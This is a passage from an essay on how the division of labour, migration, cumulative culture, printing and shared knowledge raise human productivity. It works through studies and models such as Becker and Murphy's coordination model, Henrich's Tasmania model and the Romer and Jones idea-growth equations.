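So the pin factory is decent evidence for a gain of about twofold from dividing the work, but poor evidence for a gain of several hundredfold. Peaucelle and Guthrie, in a passage quoted by Adam Smith's Lost Legacy (2013), add that the weakness of the example doesn't limit the reach of Smith's economic ideas. A pin is simple enough for one person to know everything about making it, which isn't true of most modern products.

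### A toaster from raw materials

In 2008 the designer Thomas Thwaites bought a toaster for £3.94 and tried to make one like it himself from raw materials. According to The Independent's *How to make a toaster*, he took the original apart and found 404 parts made of at least 36 materials. He then spent nine months on the project, travelled 2,000 miles around Britain and destroyed three microwaves. Dezeen reports that he limited himself to five materials: iron, copper, plastic, nickel and mica. He collected mica from Scottish mountains and copper from acidic water on the island of Anglesey, and built a furnace out of hairdryers and a chimney pot.

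Thomas Thwaites spent £1,187.54 building a toaster from scratch, according to the Victoria and Albert Museum's record for *The Toaster Project*. That is about 300 times the shop price. If we value his time at £1,000 a month, the total is over £10,000, or about 2,600 times the shop price. His toaster was also worse than the shop's, because its heating element melted after a few seconds on mains electricity.

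Compared with one person, the world economy cuts the cost of making a toaster by two and a half to three and a half orders of magnitude. This is in some ways an underestimate, because Thwaites relied on trains, hairdryers and books that other people had made, and he would probably never have finished without them.

But he made only one toaster. The factory's first toaster would also have cost thousands of pounds if it had been the only one, since somebody had to design it and make the moulds, and his second would have cost far less than his first. The comparison therefore combines the effects of specialisation with those of mass production, machinery, cheap labour and several thousand years of accumulated knowledge about metals. It shows that our prosperity depends on an enormous division of labour. It is much less useful for estimating what we would gain by dividing labour further, because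 almost everyone in a modern economy already relies on specialists to make goods like toasters.

### The same person in another country

Migration provides a better comparison, and a cleaner test of Herbert Simon's estimate that social capital multiplies incomes in rich countries about tenfold. A nurse who moves from Lagos to Houston arrives with the same knowledge, but she now works with different colleagues, equipment and laws.

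*The Place Premium* (Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett, 2008) compared the wages of workers in the United States with those of similar workers who had stayed in their home countries. The median ratio of US to home wages was 2.7, for Bolivia, and the highest estimate was 8.4, for Nigeria. People who emigrate may be more capable than people of the same age and schooling who stay, so part of the wage gap may reflect differences in ability. *Bounding the Price Equivalent* (Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett, 2016) calculated lower bounds that account for such differences, and found that barriers to migration are equivalent to more than $13,700 a year for the average low-skilled man.

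They also suggest that these barriers may cost the world trillions of dollars a year. Even $10 trillion would be less than a tenth of world output.

Hendricks and Schoellman (2017), in *Human Capital and Development Accounting*, avoided much of the selection problem by comparing the same people's earnings before and after they migrated. They used earnings reported in a survey of immigrants who received permanent residence in the United States in 2003. Those from the poorest countries had earned an average of $2.82 an hour before they moved, adjusted for the cost of living, and earned $8.91 afterward, 3.2 times as much. Output per worker in the United States was 31.8 times as high as in their home countries.

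If moving changed everything except the worker, then the country accounts for a factor of 3.2 and the worker for the remaining factor of ten:

31.8 ≈ 3.2 × 10

The country accounts for about a third of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude. Across all immigrants from countries with less than a quarter of US output per worker, Hendricks and Schoellman attributed 38 percent of the gap to the country and 62 percent to human capital, meaning the skills and abilities that people bring with them. They rounded these figures to 40 and 60 percent in the 2018 published version.

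Most of the immigrants took jobs in lower-paid occupations than they had held at home. If this was because employers didn't recognise their skills, their new wages understate what they could produce. Correcting for this reduces human capital's share to about half, and the country itself would then account for a factor of between five and six for people from the poorest places. Less educated immigrants also gained more. In one comparison, those who had never been to high school gained about 80 percent more than those with college degrees.

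These studies isolate what happens when one person joins a different economy, but they don't show why that economy is more productive. The country's share includes machines, roads, courts, technology and the division of labour, all of which differ between Nigeria and the United States. It therefore probably overstates what organisation alone can do for a given worker.

It may be too low in another respect, because organisation also affects which skills people have. A heart surgeon can spend ten years learning to operate only because there are hospitals, anaesthetists and enough patients. Hendricks and Schoellman count her skill as human capital, but it would hardly exist in a village of 200 people. Simon would have counted much of it as social capital, so a gain of three to eight times from crossing the border doesn't necessarily contradict his tenfold estimate.

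Comparing companies in the same country removes most of the differences in law and infrastructure. Eric Beinhocker's chapter *Social Technology* cites McKinsey research that found large stores and efficient logistics had made Wal-Mart 40 percent more productive than its competitors. The competitors then copied Wal-Mart and raised their own productivity by 28 percent in the late 1990s. Beinhocker thinks organisation contributed more to these gains than computers did, although the logistics depended on computers. The gains were important for a whole industry, but they were less than a factor of two, even though this was one of the most successful reorganisations of its time.

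### The cost of coordination

Specialists have to coordinate their work, which takes more effort as their number grows. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so there are 45 pairs in a group of 10 and 499,500 in a group of 1,000. Suppose each pair has to talk for one minute a week. In the group of 1,000, each person spends nearly 17 hours a week talking. In a group of 2,401, talking fills a 40-hour week and leaves no time for other work.

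Large groups avoid this by arranging work so that most pairs never need to talk. If everyone reports to one manager, a group of 1,000 needs only 999 links, although the manager has to handle all of them. Prices can also reduce the need to talk, as Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945. When wheat becomes scarce and its price rises, a baker can use less of it without knowing the cause. But these methods also take work. The French pin-makers sent their pins out to women who fixed the heads on at home. To prevent theft, the pin-makers weighed the metal when it left and again when it came back, and kept an account for each woman.

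Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, built a model of this trade-off. Making a product requires a large number of tasks, and completing one task faster is useless unless the others keep up. The members of a team share the tasks equally. In a larger team, each person has fewer tasks and can spend more time getting good at each one, so output per person rises. The cost of coordination per person rises as well. In slightly simplified notation, net output per person is:

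*y* = *Kn*ᵃ − *cn*ᵇ

Here *n* is the size of the team, *K* depends on how much its members know, *c* is the level of coordination costs, *a* measures how strongly specialisation raises output, and *b* measures how quickly coordination costs grow. If *b* is larger than *a*, there is a best team size:

*n* = (*aK*/*bc*)^(1/(*b* − *a*))

Becker and Murphy didn't estimate the model's parameters, so the values here are only illustrative: *K* is 1, *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.05. If every pair has to coordinate, the output lost to coordination per person grows roughly in proportion to the size of the team, so *b* is 1. A person working alone produces 0.95, and a team of 10 produces about 2.7 per member. Output per member peaks at 5 in a team of 100, which loses half of its gross output to coordination. In larger teams, these losses grow faster than the gains from specialization, and a team of 400 produces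 nothing. The team of 100 produces about 5.3 times as much per person as someone working alone, and about 530 times as much in total.

In the model, better organisation could also lead to a much larger gain. If coordination cost a tenth as much in this example, the best team size would rise to 10,000 people and output per person would rise tenfold. Cutting the cost a hundredfold would raise output per person a hundredfold. This is probably the best argument in economics for the kind of system that Engelbart and Williams had in mind.

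But the gain depends heavily on *a*. If *a* is 0.15 instead of 0.5, making coordination ten times cheaper raises output per person by only about 50 percent, and a hundredfold gain requires coordination to become roughly 200 billion times cheaper. The first few divisions of a job probably bring much larger gains than later ones, as the French workshops suggest, so *a* may not stay high as teams get very large.

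Becker and Murphy used the model to dispute Smith's view that the size of the market is the main limit on specialisation. Most large cities have many paediatricians with the same skills. Each could specialise in a few diseases, but parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several. Becker and Murphy also asked why the pin factories of Smith's time did not merge and divide the work more finely, and suggested that the cost of coordinating a larger factory may have exceeded the gain. Peaucelle's evidence suggests a simpler explanation, that dividing the work more finely would have brought hardly any gain.

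In the model, knowledge makes specialisation more worthwhile. At most 15 percent of doctors specialised in the nineteenth century, compared with more than 75 percent of American doctors by the late twentieth. Specialists also absorb new knowledge more easily, so knowledge and specialisation can reinforce each other. Suppose *K* is proportional to knowledge raised to the power *g*. Growth then speeds up if *g* is greater than 1 − *a*/*b* and eventually stops if it is smaller. This threshold is 0.5 in the example where *a* is 0.5, and 0.85 where *a* is 0.15. A better division of labour could therefore produce continuing accumulation instead of a one-off gain, but only if additional knowledge remains useful enough. The model leaves out the further benefit that everyone can use the same idea at once.

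### Effort and speed in larger teams

People also tend to try less hard in larger groups. Beinhocker gives the example of a hunter who spends 500 kilocalories on a hunt and has a 20 percent chance of killing an animal worth 2,500, so on average he breaks even. If three hunters together have a 90 percent chance, each can expect 750 kilocalories, or 1.5 times what he spends. But a hunter who runs a little slower than the others might spend only 400 and still get his share of the meat. In a team of 100, someone who slacks off bears only a hundredth of the loss.

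The French engineer Max Ringelmann had men pull on a rope. In the figures that psychologists usually cite, each man in a group of eight pulled only about half as hard as he did alone. Some of this loss came from poor timing, but people also made less effort. In 1974 Alan Ingham and colleagues blindfolded people who were pulling alone, and they pulled less hard when they believed that others were pulling with them. Employers can reduce this problem by paying for each person's output, as the French pin merchants did, but that is difficult when nobody can tell who contributed what.

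Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, observed in 1975 that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later, because the existing programmers have to stop and train the new ones. Groups also don't always find a good way to divide the work. In a laboratory experiment by Klockmann, von Schenk and von Siemens (2021), group members had to decide who would learn common knowledge and who would become a manager with rarer knowledge. Most groups eventually found the efficient arrangement, but some settled on a worse one.

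Team size seems to affect what researchers produce as well as how much. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (a co-author of the essay on the next intelligence explosion) studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They called a work disruptive if later researchers cited it without citing the work it was based on. Small teams tended to produce more disruptive work, and large teams tended to develop existing ideas.

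This is a reason to doubt that merging all researchers into one system would increase discoveries in proportion to its size. It doesn't show that a large team would do better if we split it up, because some problems, such as running a particle accelerator, need a thousand people, and citations are an imperfect measure of originality. A group that wants both kinds of work probably needs many small teams that can ignore one another for a while.

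### What cities gain from size

Cities can be used to measure how economic output changes with size when millions of people can specialise and trade with one another. In 2007 Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues reported that a city's economic output grows roughly as its population to the power of 1.15. Output per person then grows as population to the power of 0.15, so doubling a city's population raises output per person by about 11 percent (2^0.15 ≈ 1.11).

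A city of 10 million people produces about 40,000 times as much as a town of 1,000. But it has 10,000 times as many people, so output per person is only about four times as high. By the same formula, a tenfold gain per person over the town would require a city of 4.6 billion people, more than half of humanity, and a hundredfold gain would require about 20 quadrillion.

Even 11 percent probably overstates the effect of size itself. Becker and Murphy point out that skilled people tend to move to cities, which raises output per person there without making anyone more productive. Cosma Shalizi reanalysed the American data in 2011 and found that population predicts relatively little of the difference in output per person between cities. He attributed most of what remained to specialist services, such as finance, which produce a lot per worker and concentrate in large cities. Only a limited number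 of cities can be financial centres, so the others can't all expect the same gain from growing.

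## Keeping knowledge and building on it across generations

Pooling judgements and dividing work raise what a group can do at one time, but the next generation has to start again unless people pass on what they know. If they do, small gains can compound. A craft that improves by 3 percent each 25-year generation will be a hundred times better after about 3,900 years, but it won't improve at all if each generation also forgets 3 percent.

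Researchers call the result cumulative culture: skills and knowledge that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. People do lose skills, sometimes for thousands of years, so it is slightly too optimistic to compare the process to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only forwards, as researchers often do.

### How the ratchet works

Suppose the best fishing net in a village catches 100 fish a day, and twenty apprentices copy it. Most of them make small mistakes, so their nets catch 90 fish on average, but one happens to tie a tighter mesh and catches 104. If the next apprentices all copy that net, and their copies again catch 10 fewer fish on average than the original, the average will rise from 90 to 94. The new nets will also vary, so one of them may catch more than 104.

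If the apprentices had copied perfectly, the catch would have stayed at 100, so the ratchet needs some mistakes. It also needs learners who prefer to copy the better nets. If the next apprentices had picked nets at random, their average would have fallen from 90 to 80.

*A Neural Network model of Cultural Evolution* (Cox and Adams, 2026) shows in a simple simulation how much it matters that learners prefer teachers with better ideas. Each of its 100 agents is a single artificial neuron that can settle on either of two solutions, and the one that is harder to find represents the more useful idea. When one agent started with the harder solution and learned indiscriminately from the other 99, it switched to the easier one. When agents learned more from teachers who were closer to the harder solution, that solution eventually spread from the one agent to all the others. But the simulation gives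 agents this preference from the start, whereas a real farmer trying to copy the best grower in the valley may mistake good rain for skill and copy the wrong person.

Learners can improve a technology without understanding why it works. In a 2019 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, people in a chain took turns adjusting the weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. The wheels got faster from one person to the next, but later participants understood the physics no better than earlier ones. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still treats the role of causal reasoning in cumulative culture as an open question, since these results don't rule out that reasoning helps.

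### What other animals can learn from one another

Two experiments published in 2024 challenge the view, common until recently, that only humans can learn from others what they could not work out alone. On this view, a young chimpanzee may get a hint from its elders about where to fish for termites, but it reinvents the technique for itself.

*Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a Zambian sanctuary. The researchers gave them a box that dispensed peanuts. To get the peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open while putting the ball in, and push it shut. In three months, with about 75 balls lying nearby, none managed it. The researchers then trained one female in each group. Of the other 64 chimpanzees, 14 learned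 to work the box, all after watching at least nine successes, while another watched 289 times and never learned.

In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) gave bees a box with two tabs. A bee had to push a blue tab aside, for no reward, before it could push a red one and reach sugar water. Three colonies without a trained bee had access to the boxes for 36 to 72 hours, and no bee opened one. Training bees to demonstrate the solution took two days and required a temporary reward under the blue tab. But 5 of 15 untrained bees learned to open the box without that reward after foraging alongside a demonstrator for at most 13 hours.

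The contrast between how the animals did with and without a demonstrator is striking, especially for an insect, and is good evidence that animals can keep a skill they are very unlikely to invent. Failing for three months, or for 72 hours, doesn't prove that an animal could never find the solution, however. The results are also much weaker evidence that animals can accumulate skills, because the experimenters supplied the invention and no animal then built on it. In Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate*, Van Leeuwen also pointed out that this is only one study and that humans are much more inclined to copy one another.

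Some animals have improved on what others did. Pairs of homing pigeons find more efficient routes when researchers keep replacing one member with a newcomer, although a single pigeon could in principle have found the same routes. Japanese macaques began by rinsing sand off sweet potatoes in a stream, and within a decade they were dipping them in seawater between bites, perhaps for the flavour.

If animals can accumulate culture too, accumulation alone can't explain why only humans have cities. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) compared human culture with animal cultures and with other ways parents influence their offspring, such as chemical changes that affect how genes work. They concluded that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans, and that human culture differs mainly in the open-ended range of things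 it can produce. Morgan explains in Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) that the other systems develop for a while and then run into limits. For millions of years, for instance, each new leafcutter queen has carried a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start her own colony. The fungus has become genetically different from its wild relatives, but the ants still grow only fungus.

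Morgan suspects that animals are limited by how they think about what they are doing. Cooking porridge for his sons involves fetching pots, measuring ingredients, stirring and serving, and each of these has steps of its own. An animal that can't imagine such nested goals can't learn a procedure built from them, however well it copies.

The hypothesis is plausible, though the only evidence that human culture can keep accumulating indefinitely is that it hasn't stopped so far. The hypothesis also doesn't imply that accumulation will be fast. People with modern brains presumably had open-ended culture throughout the period when the human population took hundreds of thousands of years to double.

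### Henrich's model

In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich turned the ratchet into an equation, which shows when a population will gain skill and when it will lose it. In Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, everyone in each new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Average skill then changes in each generation by:

Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln *N*)

- z̄ is the average skill of the population, and Δz̄ is how much it changes from one generation to the next.
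- α is how far a typical copy falls short of the expert's skill. It is large for things that are hard to learn by watching.
- β is how widely the copies vary. It is large if people make very different guesses about what the expert is doing.
- ε is Euler's constant, about 0.577.
- *N* is the number of people who can learn from one another, which may include several bands that meet regularly.

The equation takes the expert's lead and subtracts what is lost in copying. The expert, the best of *N* people, is better than the average person by β ln *N* on average. People who copy the expert fall short by an average of α − βε, which is slightly less than α because a few lucky copies raise the average. If the lead is larger than the loss, the new generation will be better than the old one.

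Setting the change to zero gives the population at which skill neither rises nor falls:

*N*\* = e^(α/β − ε)

Below this threshold, each generation is less skilled than the last. Henrich's reference points for Tasmania include a drop in *N* from 4,000 to 1,000. The table shows how such a drop affects skills of different difficulty.

| Difficulty (α/β) | Threshold population | Change per generation, *N* = 4,000 | Change per generation, *N* = 1,000 |
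|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.9β | +2.5β |
| 7 | 620 | +1.9β | +0.5β |
| 8 | 1,700 | +0.9β | −0.5β |
| 9 | 4,500 | −0.1β | −1.5β |

After the drop, people keep getting better at the easier skills, but more slowly. A skill with a difficulty of 8 goes from improving to fading, although nobody has become less intelligent. At that difficulty, only about one copier in 3,000 does better than the expert, so a group of 1,000 will often go a generation without anyone surpassing the previous generation's best.

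Because *N* appears only inside a logarithm, even very large increases in population have modest effects. Multiplying *N* by 1,000 adds β ln 1,000, or about 6.9β, to the change in each generation. The gap between the best of a million people and the best of a thousand is only as large as the gap between the best of a thousand and an average person.

Whether 6.9β is a lot depends on what *z* measures. If *z* is the number of fish caught in a day, the larger population gains a fixed number of extra fish each generation, so its percentage growth keeps slowing. If *z* is the logarithm of the catch, each generation multiplies the catch instead. With β at 0.1, a population with a thousand times as many learners would then double its catch relative to the smaller population's every generation, and its advantage would reach a hundredfold within seven generations. Henrich didn't estimate α or β for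 any real skill, although he hoped that experimental archaeologists would. The equation is therefore better at showing when a population will lose skill than at showing how much it can gain.

It also shows that better teaching can make up for a much smaller population. Halving α from 8β to 4β has the same effect as multiplying the population by about 55. But if teaching made every copy identical, β would also fall to zero and nobody would ever improve on the expert.

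### Tasmania

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans began to arrive in the eighteenth century, perhaps 4,000 people lived there. Henrich leaves out children and assumes that men and women learned different skills, so he puts *N*, the number of people who shared a given set of skills, at about 1,000. The Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools. People 200 kilometres away on the mainland had nearly all of these plus hundreds of more specialised ones, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers.

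Earlier Tasmanians apparently had more tools. At one site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every 3 stone tools from about 7,000 years ago, and one for every 15 from about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared, and so did fish bones, about 3,800 years ago. Tasmanians in historical times were disgusted by the idea of eating fish. Stone tools got finer while bone tools declined.

This fits the model's prediction that a smaller population loses its hardest skills while still improving the easy ones. Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities, so his explanation doesn't depend on the Tasmanians having been less capable.

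The speed of the decline is a problem for the model, though. With a difficulty of 8 and 1,000 learners, average skill falls by about half of β in each generation. Within 14 generations, or about 350 years, the best bone-worker on the island would be no better than an average one had been before. But bone tools took more than 4,000 years to disappear. The model could produce such a slow decline only if the population stayed very close to the threshold for most of that time.

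Archaeologists have also questioned whether the losses happened, and whether they left Tasmanians worse off. Everett Bassett suggested that the early fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, so Tasmanians may never have fished. Others have argued that giving up fish made sense on an island with plenty of seals and seabirds, or that grease kept people warmer than clothes would have.

Henrich's best reply is a comparison with Tierra del Fuego, which is colder than Tasmania and has much the same wildlife. Like the Tasmanians, the people there relied on seals, but they also fished with nets, sewed cloaks and leggings, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. There were at least twice as many of them, and they had contact with larger groups to the north. It is hard to see why bone tools and winter clothes would have been useful there but useless in Tasmania. Still, the two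 places have different histories, so the comparison can't show that population was the difference that mattered.

A more direct objection is that Tasmanian technology may not have become simpler overall. According to *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, a later review of the archaeology found that Tasmanians lost some simple bone tools but later made more complex things, including stone tools, clothes and canoes. If that is right, this is almost the opposite of what the model predicts.

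The people of the Torres Islands in the Pacific also lost a useful skill. Their ancestors must have arrived in seaworthy canoes, but the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported in 1912 that they had only bamboo rafts too flimsy for fishing, despite having timber for canoes and plenty of reason to want them. This supports the claim that small isolated groups can lose important knowledge, even if Tasmania turns out to be a poor example.

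### The case against population size

*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) challenges the model's assumption that people copy the best expert, on which its result depends. In simulations where people copied only a parent, or followed the majority, larger populations were no more skilled. When people copied at random, population size affected skill only within a certain range. Several studies of small societies suggest that people learn mostly from their parents at first, and later from others they choose in various ways.

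Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that a fall in skill would make people give up a tool. A group that lost some of its best net-makers could practise more. If it caught 90 fish a day instead of 100, it might also have fewer people to feed, so it could keep using nets. In the model, "complex" means "hard to copy", which is only one of several possible definitions. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) found in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* that population matters much less under Herbert Simon's definition, which concerns how much the parts of a thing depend on one another.

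Henrich had considered the possibility that people learn mostly from their parents. If they copy the best expert only a fraction *p* of the time, and a parent otherwise, his equation becomes:

Δz̄ = *p*[−α + β(ε + ln *N*)]

Skill then changes more slowly, but the threshold is the same. However, this requires children to lose nothing, on average, when they copy their parents. That seems unlikely for a skill so difficult that nearly everyone who copies the expert falls short. If copying a parent loses as much as copying an expert, *p* reduces only the benefit of choosing the expert:

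Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + *p* ln *N*)

With a difficulty of 8 and *p* at one half, the threshold rises from about 1,700 people to about 2.8 million. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because skills would vary more between families than the equation assumes. But few prehistoric populations approached a million, so either people learned from experts most of the time or they copied difficult skills much more accurately than these values imply. The critics therefore seem right that the model is fragile, although they haven't shown that population had no effect.

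### Comparing islands and toolkits

In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared population size with the number of kinds of fishing and shellfish-gathering tools in ten island societies of Oceania. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds. Hawaii had 250 times as many people (275,000) and 5.5 times as many kinds of tools (71). Across all ten societies, a population ten times as large was associated with about 1.9 times as many kinds of tools.

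Ten islands is a small sample, and Hawaii accounts for much of the range. The other islands vary widely, with 43 kinds of tools on Yap and only 19 in the Trobriands, which had more people. If the pattern nevertheless held at any population size, a hundredfold increase in kinds of tools would require more than 20 million times as many people. Like Henrich's logarithm, this pattern implies that increasing the population has a very weak effect.

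A tool count also gives a new kind of fish hook the same weight as an outrigger canoe. But it does measure a gain for each person, since any islander can learn to make any of the 71 tools. The 5.5-fold gain is therefore in the range of tools each person can learn to make, not in the number of tools per head.

Comparisons elsewhere have had mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* covers 40 small-scale farming and herding groups. Population size explained 27 percent of the variation in the number of kinds of food-getting tools and 39 percent of the variation in the total number of parts. However, *Tool use as adaptation*, by the same research team, reports that the toolkits of North American hunter-gatherers depended more on the risk of going hungry. People in riskier environments had more elaborate tools.

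Hunter-gatherers may be a poor test because bands visit one another and exchange members. A band of 50 people could belong to a network of 5,000, in which case the band's size would be a poor measure of *N*. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* suggests that such contact can enlarge a group's range of tools by letting it combine features from elsewhere. Better tools could also cause larger populations, by helping to feed more people.

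### Group size in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid reverse causation by choosing the group size themselves. In 2013 Derex and three colleagues had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Everyone saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then tried to make them over several rounds while learning from the rest of the group. Larger groups lost less of the original skill, improved on it more often, and were more likely to keep making both tools.

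In a 2014 experiment by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, chains of people learned to edit images with access to the work of either one or five people from the previous generation. By the tenth generation, the worst person with five teachers did better than the best person with one.

*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports the opposite result for paper planes. People who could study four planes from the previous generation had better ones to copy than people who could study only one. But the planes improved over the generations only when people saw a single plane, and then only about as much as when individuals practised alone. Four planes may have been more than participants could keep in mind.

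*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a 2024 review of such experiments, concludes that accumulation is more likely in larger or partly connected groups. That seems fair, but the paper-plane results suggest that more teachers help only if learners can work out which one to copy and have enough time to do it. These experiments last hours and involve small groups, so they are more reliable evidence of whether group size matters than of how much it matters.

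### How connected a group should be

A group can discover more when its members don't all see each other's results. In 2016 Derex and Boyd tested this with groups of six people, who combined ingredients on a computer to make medicines. In some groups everyone could see everyone else's results, while other groups were only partly connected. Members of the fully connected groups quickly copied whoever was doing best, so they all ended up working on the same kind of medicine. The partly connected groups kept several approaches going for longer, and some of them made complex medicines that no fully connected group found.

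Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, give the electric car as an example. In 1900, electric cars made up more than a third of the cars manufactured in the United States. The Model T beat them on price and range in 1908, and they largely vanished for a century. An isolated region that had never seen a Model T might have kept improving them.

Real groups can therefore have too little contact or too much. Henrich and Muthukrishna think too little has been the more common problem in history, because growing populations tend to break apart. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) argues that our capacity for cumulative culture evolved among hunter-gatherers who lived in small camps but moved freely between them. This sounds close to the partly connected condition.

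This is a problem for Andy Williams's GCI, whose members could all reuse one another's reasoning. A platform that instantly showed everyone the best current solution to a problem might help them a great deal today but leave them with worse solutions in 20 years. A designer could deal with this by keeping some groups apart for a while, but then more sharing would no longer always be better.

Accumulating knowledge also leaves each generation with more to learn, as *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* emphasises. Suppose a craft takes ten years to master, people start at 15, and each generation adds something that takes one more year to learn. After 30 generations, apprentices will be 55 before they can improve anything. Specialisation postpones the problem by giving each person less to learn, but it also leaves fewer people who know each skill. If a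 town has two clockmakers and an epidemic kills both, the town loses the craft. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* summarises a model in which specialisation increases what a population knows but makes that knowledge less likely to survive a sharp fall in population.

### Writing and print

Writing lets people learn from an expert who died long ago, and it lowers α for anything that words and diagrams can describe. But manuscripts can be lost. Sophocles wrote more than 120 plays, and only seven survive complete. If a single copy has an even chance of lasting a century, ten copies kept in different places have less than one chance in a thousand of all being lost in that time. Printing made it cheap to produce hundreds of copies.

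Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden estimated that western Europeans produced about 5 million manuscripts in the fifteenth century and about a billion printed books in the eighteenth. That is about a 200-fold increase in total and roughly a hundredfold increase per person. Few technologies have increased any knowledge-related output by so much. However, the increase is in copies, and extra copies of the same book contain no new knowledge.

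In 2011 the economist Jeremiah Dittmar compared European cities where printers set up presses before 1500 with similar cities where they didn't. The cities with presses had not been growing faster beforehand, but between 1500 and 1600 their populations grew 60 percent faster. Printers may have chosen cities that were already likely to grow, so Dittmar also used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg had developed his press. Cities closer to Mainz tended to get presses earlier for reasons that had little to do with their prospects, and Dittmar still found that presses were linked to faster growth.

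If an ordinary city grew by 30 percent over the century, a city with a press, growing 60 percent faster, would have grown by 48 percent and ended up only about 14 percent larger. Repeating that gain every century would take about 3,500 years to produce a hundredfold difference.

This may understate the value of printing, because cities without presses could still buy books, or overstate it, because some of the extra residents presumably moved from other towns. Population is also only a rough guide to wealth or knowledge. But even if the true effect was several times larger, printing, one of the most important inventions in history, produced a gain of only a small multiple over a century.

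Libraries let people read books without buying them. Enrico Berkes and Peter Nencka studied American towns that qualified for a grant from Andrew Carnegie to build a public library. They compared the towns that built one with those that turned the grant down. In the towns with new libraries, patenting rose by about a tenth over the following 20 years. A second library would probably have added less, so we can't assume that this gain would repeat every 20 years.

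### Journals and shared collections

When the First World War began in 1914, researchers in the Allied countries and in Germany and its allies largely stopped receiving each other's journals, and a boycott of German and Austrian scientists continued after the war. To study the effects of this loss, Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger (2018) compared scientists whose fields had depended on the best research from abroad with those whose fields had depended on the best research at home.

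Afterwards, scientists who had relied on foreign research published fewer papers in leading journals, produced less work that was nominated for a Nobel Prize, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. Productivity fell about twice as much for those who had relied on the top 1 percent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 percent.

The war disrupted science in many other ways, but comparing scientists within the same countries removes much of that effect. The difference between the top 1 and top 3 percent suggests that losing a small amount of outstanding work does more harm than losing a larger amount of good work. An archive could therefore become much more useful by helping people find its best contents, even if nothing were added to it.

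Some knowledge can't be passed on through journals alone. A biologist who wants to build on a colleague's experiment may need the same strain of bacteria, but the colleague may have lost it or the sample may be contaminated. Biological resource centres keep certified samples and send them to anyone who asks. Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern (2011) studied collections that moved to such a centre for reasons unrelated to their scientific value, for example because their previous host could no longer maintain them. They compared citations to the papers that had first described these samples with citations to similar papers whose samples had not moved. After the move, citations to the first group rose by more than half, and on some estimates more than doubled.

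A doubling could in principle compound to more than a hundredfold gain after seven rounds, if every discovery led to twice as many further discoveries and each of those did the same. But citations partly measure attention. A researcher who can now easily order one strain of bacteria may work on it instead of another, so one paper gains citations that another would have received. Easier access to samples doesn't double the number of researchers, so the gain in total knowledge is probably smaller than the gain for each deposited sample.

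## How more minds and more ideas raise output

People can use a stored discovery for centuries, and any number of them can use it at once. Suppose ten bakers with ten ovens make 1,000 loaves a day. To make 2,000, the owner has to hire ten more bakers and buy ten more ovens, but all twenty bakers can use the same recipe. The recipe is therefore non-rival, whereas the ovens are rival because two people can't fill the same oven at once.

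Economists often write output as:

*Y* = *A* × *F*(*K*, *L*)

Here *K* is machines and buildings, *L* is workers, and *A* is productivity, which depends largely on ideas. Doubling *K* and *L* doubles output. If people also find ideas that double *A*, output quadruples. Economists call this increasing returns because doubling every input, including ideas, more than doubles output.

Discovering an idea also takes the same work however many people use it. A recipe that gets 1 percent more bread out of each baker might add 10 loaves a day at one bakery and 10,000 at a thousand bakeries of the same size. A larger population therefore gains more from each idea, and it presumably has more people who will come up with one. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, mentions a television character who planned to have six children in the hope that one of them would solve the world's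 population problem.

### The idea equation

In 1990, the economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on non-rival ideas. He assumed that each researcher raises productivity by a fixed percentage a year, no matter how much people already know. Doubling the number of researchers would then permanently double the growth rate of productivity. He saw no sign at the time that opportunities for research were running out.

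But the number of American researchers rose enormously during the twentieth century, and growth did not speed up. Charles Jones pointed this out in 1995 and proposed an equation in which past discoveries make new ones harder. In the notation of later work, it is:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *S* × *A*⁻ᵝ

*S* is research effort, such as the number of researchers, *c* is a constant, and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. If β is 0, this is Romer's theory. If β is 1, doubling productivity halves what each researcher adds to the growth rate, and if β is 3, doubling productivity cuts it to an eighth.

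In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) distinguishes this "fishing-out" effect from a "stepping-on-toes" effect, in which researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A more general version of the equation allows for this duplication by raising *S* to a power of at most 1.

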